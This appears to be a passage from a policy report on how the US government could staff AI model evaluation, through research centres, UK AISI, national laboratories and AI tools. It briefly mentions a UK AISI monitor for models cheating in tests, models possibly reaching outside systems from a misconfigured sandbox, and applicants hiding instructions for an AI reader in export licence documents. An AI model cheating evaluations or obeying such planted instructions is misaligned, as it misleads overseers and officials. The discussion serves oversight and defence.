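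Neither version is law. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for rules on frontier models but describes their scope and timing as uncertain under a divided government.

### Research centres as assessors

The US government already pays for research centres that do classified technical work without being part of the civil service. Universities or nonprofits usually run these federally funded research and development centres under long-term agreements with an agency. Examples of these centres include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

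The Federation of American Scientists wants four such centres to test models under Executive Order 14409, which leaves the NSA to decide which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered". Its proposal has five steps:

1. The agencies that the order names write the secret benchmark, as they do now.
2. A developer volunteers a model, and the Defense Department assigns it to a centre.
3. The centre tests the model in a sealed environment and keeps the logs and code.
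4. A classified report states whether the model exceeds each threshold, does not exceed it, or remains undetermined.
5. The director of the NSA makes the final decision.

Allowing the third answer is a good idea because a benchmark score can be too close to the threshold to justify either of the other two. The logs would also let someone else find a broken task or a misconfigured tool later.

The Federation suggests planning for $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that, but says the Defense Department and the centres would have to make a firm estimate. The first-year figure is two to five times CAISI's current funding. The Federation also suggests a smaller one-year pilot. It accepts that an extra organisation would add coordination time but does not say how much. Even an extra week would matter, because the order allows at most 30 days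 of early access.

These centres would be independent of the developers, because the centres' agreements restrict outside work, but less independent of the government. The Defense Department would pay them, and it includes the NSA, which helps write the benchmark and makes the decision. A centre could still catch technical mistakes, but it might hesitate to say the benchmark itself was poor.

A second proposal from the Federation of American Scientists would create a new centre at the Commerce Department, the National AI Laboratory. It could pay more than the civil service, and its engineers could test models and help decide which chips and models need export controls. The export control work would make it one of the few substitutes of much use to BIS. A small version would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. Recent centres have taken about 18 months to set up, so a new one would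 be ready no sooner than a rebuilt government team.

The Energy Department's laboratories are available sooner and can handle nuclear secrets. IFP already assumed such help when it estimated CAISI's staffing, but it may not be free. The draft Great American AI Act would set up a programme for the laboratories to develop automated tests, but they would charge for their resources unless the commerce secretary waived the fee.

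### Relying on an ally

CAISI and UK AISI have agreed to share research and testing. UK AISI has the larger team, which can get the best performance out of a model, attack its safeguards and run hacking tests on simulated networks. OpenAI and Anthropic already act on the team's findings. If CAISI had to drop some general hacking tests, it could probably use UK AISI's results instead with little loss.

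American officials could rely on British testing only while the British had access to the models, and in September the White House reportedly asked developers to hold them back. To use British results, American officials would have to allow British testing early enough for the results to influence their own decisions.

An allied institute also chooses its tests to answer its own ministers' questions. British ministers may care little how far Chinese models lag behind American ones, for example, but American officials cite such comparisons in arguments about chip exports. UK AISI also cannot tell the NSA whether a model passes a secret American threshold unless it is allowed to see the test.

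Even a strong partner makes mistakes, as UK AISI did in its July hacking tests. OpenAI describes another case, in which the testing company Irregular misconfigured an environment meant to keep models off the internet. A government that uses either organization's results needs to know whether the models reached outside systems, because that can change what a score means.

### What AI tools can do

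AI agents are likely to be most useful for tasks where they can measure whether an attempt has worked, which make up much of a tester's work. An agent can try hundreds of scaffolds and keep the one with the highest score, as long as people hold back some tasks to check that the gain is real. It can also write a hacking task and then solve it to prove that a solution exists. But people who know the subject still need to judge whether the task resembles an attack that matters, or whether a biology question measures help that an amateur would need, because no score can settle either question.

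The best direct evidence on using AI to review transcripts comes from UK AISI's monitor for cheating, which staff had to correct repeatedly and still did not fully trust. Such a monitor can still save a lot of time. The institute later scanned about 40,000 old transcripts, which at 15 minutes each would take one person 10,000 hours to read, or more than five years of work.

There is little public evidence on how well AI screens export licences. It looks suitable for the simpler parts, such as matching names against watch lists, translating company registers and checking a chip's stated performance against the formula. Suppose that 1 per cent of the roughly 30,500 applications BIS handled in 2025 concealed a plan to divert goods. A tool that caught 90 per cent of those and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of honest ones would flag about 1,785 applications, of which 275 would be real cases. If BIS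 approved the rest automatically, officers would have far less to read, but about 30 bad applications would get through, one of which could be for thousands of chips.

A smuggler could also study the tool. An applicant might hide instructions to an AI reader in a supporting document, much as attackers hijack agents in CAISI's tests. Security engineers would have to keep testing the tool against such tricks. If the tool runs on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, officials should avoid relying on it alone to judge that company's products.

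### The work a government has to keep

| Step | Possible substitute | What government staff still do |
|---|---|---|
| Build hacking and software tests | Outside evaluators, UK AISI, AI agents | Choose the question and check the tasks |
| Build nuclear, chemical and biological tests | National laboratories | Decide who may see secret material |
| Get a model's best performance | Outside evaluators, research centres, UK AISI, AI agents | Rerun a sample with a different setup |
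| Review transcripts | AI tools and outside evaluators | Estimate how many cases the review missed |
| Analyse chips for export rules | Research centres | Set the limit and defend it in court |
| Screen licence applicants | AI tools | Read the flagged files and decide |
| Refuse a licence or restrict a model | None | All of it |

The government should set thresholds itself because doing so means deciding how much danger the public will accept. The FRONTIER Act would give part of this decision to private verifiers, who would judge whether a developer's precautions were "acceptable". The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan defines "acceptable" as good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, so verifiers would be weighing possible deaths against economic gains. The under secretary could reduce the problem by writing specific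 limits into the licensing rules, but would need specialists to draft them.

Research centres and national laboratories already handle secret information, so secrecy is less of an obstacle to using them than to using outside evaluators, most of whom cannot handle it. Representative Josh Gottheimer says outside evaluators lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The government could clear a few METR researchers, but it would still have to decide what to show them and deal with any leak.

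Only officials can make decisions that bind a company. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could then suspend the model. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. A secretary with no technical staff would have to rely on the verifier to explain the evidence and answer the developer's engineers.

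Compulsory reviews depend on staff too. Gottheimer's bill would require developers to give the NSA new models before release, but they could release a model if the agency missed its deadline of 30 days, or 60 with an extension. If the NSA were understaffed, developers could therefore often release models before it had finished reviewing them.

### Does a buyer need its own experts?

Federal contracting rules require an agency that sponsors a new research centre to show first that the government has enough expertise to judge the centre's work. The government therefore can't save most of its technical salaries by buying evaluations from such a centre and taking them on trust. The Federation of American Scientists says CAISI would supply the expertise to judge the proposed National AI Laboratory's work, so the laboratory would add to CAISI without replacing it.

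The Coast Guard relied too heavily on contractors in its Deepwater programme. In 2002 it hired a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman to plan a new fleet and manage the suppliers, partly because it had too few staff to do so itself. The contractors lengthened eight patrol boats from 110 to 123 feet. The hulls buckled, and in 2006 the Coast Guard took all eight out of service. The next year it began taking over management of the programme.

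A bad evaluation is hard to notice. A contractor's report that a model cannot break into a network looks the same whether the model is weak or the contractor used a poor scaffold. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still very difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend, so an official cannot rely on a standard checklist.

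Having experts on staff is not enough either, because a buyer also has to assign people to inspect the work and give them access to the logs and code. OpenAI has plenty of engineers who could have spotted Irregular's configuration error, but employing them did not prevent it.

Checking a contractor's work takes far fewer people than doing it all in-house. Suppose a contractor delivers 200 test tasks, ten of them faulty. Engineers who examine 20 tasks at random have about a 66 per cent chance of finding at least one faulty task, and with 60 tasks the chance is 97 per cent. If they find one, they can send the whole set back. But the engineers must be able to recognise a faulty task, which usually means they have built test tasks themselves.
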